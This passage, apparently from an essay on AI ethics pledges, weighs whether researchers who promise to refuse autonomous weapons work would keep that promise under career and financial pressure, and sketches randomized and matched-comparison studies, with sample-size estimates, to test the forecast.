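There is less reason to expect signatories to relax other precautions. The evidence for moral licensing is weak, and the evidence that virginity pledgers used condoms less doesn't transfer easily to AI research. The average effect on other precautions is probably close to zero. The most plausible harm is that someone who has promised to refuse weapons work feels safe and doesn't ask what her employer's contracts allow. Managers could similarly treat a list of signatures as a reason to skip an ethics review.

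### Why AI researchers might do better or worse

The best reason for optimism is that leading AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. A sought-after researcher can often find another employer within weeks and may already have enough money not to need one, whereas a teenager can't easily change schools to escape pressure and a junior psychologist may need a paper in an Elsevier journal to get a job. Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but ten hard-to-replace people, or perhaps Dean alone, could change its decision. If he was right, counting refusals understates what a pledge can do, because one refusal by the right person could stop a project.

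Publicity could also work better in this field. Many AI researchers know each other, so a signatory who joins a weapons company may have to explain herself to people whose opinion she values. Employers might not offer weapons work to someone whose name is on a public list. The pledge would then spare her a temptation she might not have resisted, which the forecast does not account for.

The best argument for pessimism is that the temptation to break a pledge can be much larger than in most of the studies. Keeping the pledge may mean giving up shares worth millions of dollars, and Turner imagines a company breaking up a group of dissenters with $15 million retention bonuses. Government pressure on her employer or loyalty to longtime teammates may also push a signatory to break her pledge. Liguori told the BBC that DeepMind staff feared that speaking out might end their careers, although Google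 says it has policies against retaliation. Classified work also removes the audience for a pledge, since even the people who built the model may never learn how the military used it.

AI also changes quickly enough to give signatories a respectable reason to change their minds. Hassabis told Axios that things were very different from eight to ten years earlier, because many companies and countries now had similar models. Turner quotes a book passage in which Hassabis also argues that people who draw fixed lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. Turner thinks a principle is meant to stop people from talking themselves out of it later. Hassabis has a point about badly chosen lines, but a pledge can't restrain its signatories much if they can drop it whenever they think circumstances have changed. A pledge could instead state in advance which circumstances would release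 them.

Signatories will probably keep their pledge in most cases when the forbidden work comes as an outside offer, but often break it when their own employer takes the work on. A researcher who leaves a job loses colleagues, income and perhaps a visa, none of which is at risk when declining a recruiter's offer. This difference is consistent with the central forecast, which assumes that 70 of 100 tempted signatories refuse. For example, the total would be 70 if 60 got outside offers and 51 of them refused, while the other 40 saw their employer take on the work and 19 of them refused to take part.

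### A study that would test the forecast

In the most informative study, researchers would recruit people working in AI before anyone signs and randomly ask half of them to make the pledge. The other half would get the same reminders and a statement that describes the same dangers but contains no promise. The researchers would publish their plan in advance.

That plan would need a precise definition of a breach. The definition could specify, for example, whether the pledge covers general-purpose models sold to a military, and whether someone who objects but keeps her job has broken the pledge. A panel that doesn't know who pledged would then judge the difficult cases.

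An organization with no stake in the pledge should survey both groups confidentially every year for at least five years. It would ask whether people had the chance to do the forbidden work, what they decided and what they gave up if they refused. It would also ask whether they remembered signing and what they thought they had signed. The organization should check the answers against job histories, publications, patents and public contracts. These records matter most for people who stop replying. For classified work, the study would have to rely mainly on what people were willing and legally allowed to disclose.

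The main comparison should include everyone asked to sign, not just those who faced temptation, because the pledge itself may change who gets offers. This can require a very large sample. Under the central forecast, 3.0% of the pledge group and 3.5% of the comparison group would do the forbidden work, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require nearly 20,000 people in each group. If 30% faced temptation and the pledge raised refusals among them from 65% to 80%, about 600 people per group would be enough. Both figures assume that nearly everyone asked agrees to pledge. If only half agree, the required numbers roughly quadruple. The researchers should therefore recruit at companies where the forbidden work is likely to arise, and choose a pledge that would require some sacrifice to keep.

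A cheaper study of the 2018 weapons pledge could begin now. Researchers could draw a random sample of signatories and match each one with non-signers who had similar jobs, research topics, military funding and public views before June 2018. They could compare the two groups' later jobs, patents and funding. If signatories took less weapons work, that might only be because people already inclined to avoid it were more likely to sign. But if both groups took weapons work equally often, the pledge probably didn't have a large effect.

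Because offers to work on autonomous weapons are rare, researchers could also work with a recruiter who has real vacancies. The recruiter would send the same message to signatories and matched non-signatories, and the researchers would count how many in each group asked to hear more. Replying to a recruiter is far from taking the job, and an ethics board might object to contacting people who hadn't agreed to take part. But everyone in the study would face the same offer, so a few hundred people in each group could reveal more than years of waiting for offers.
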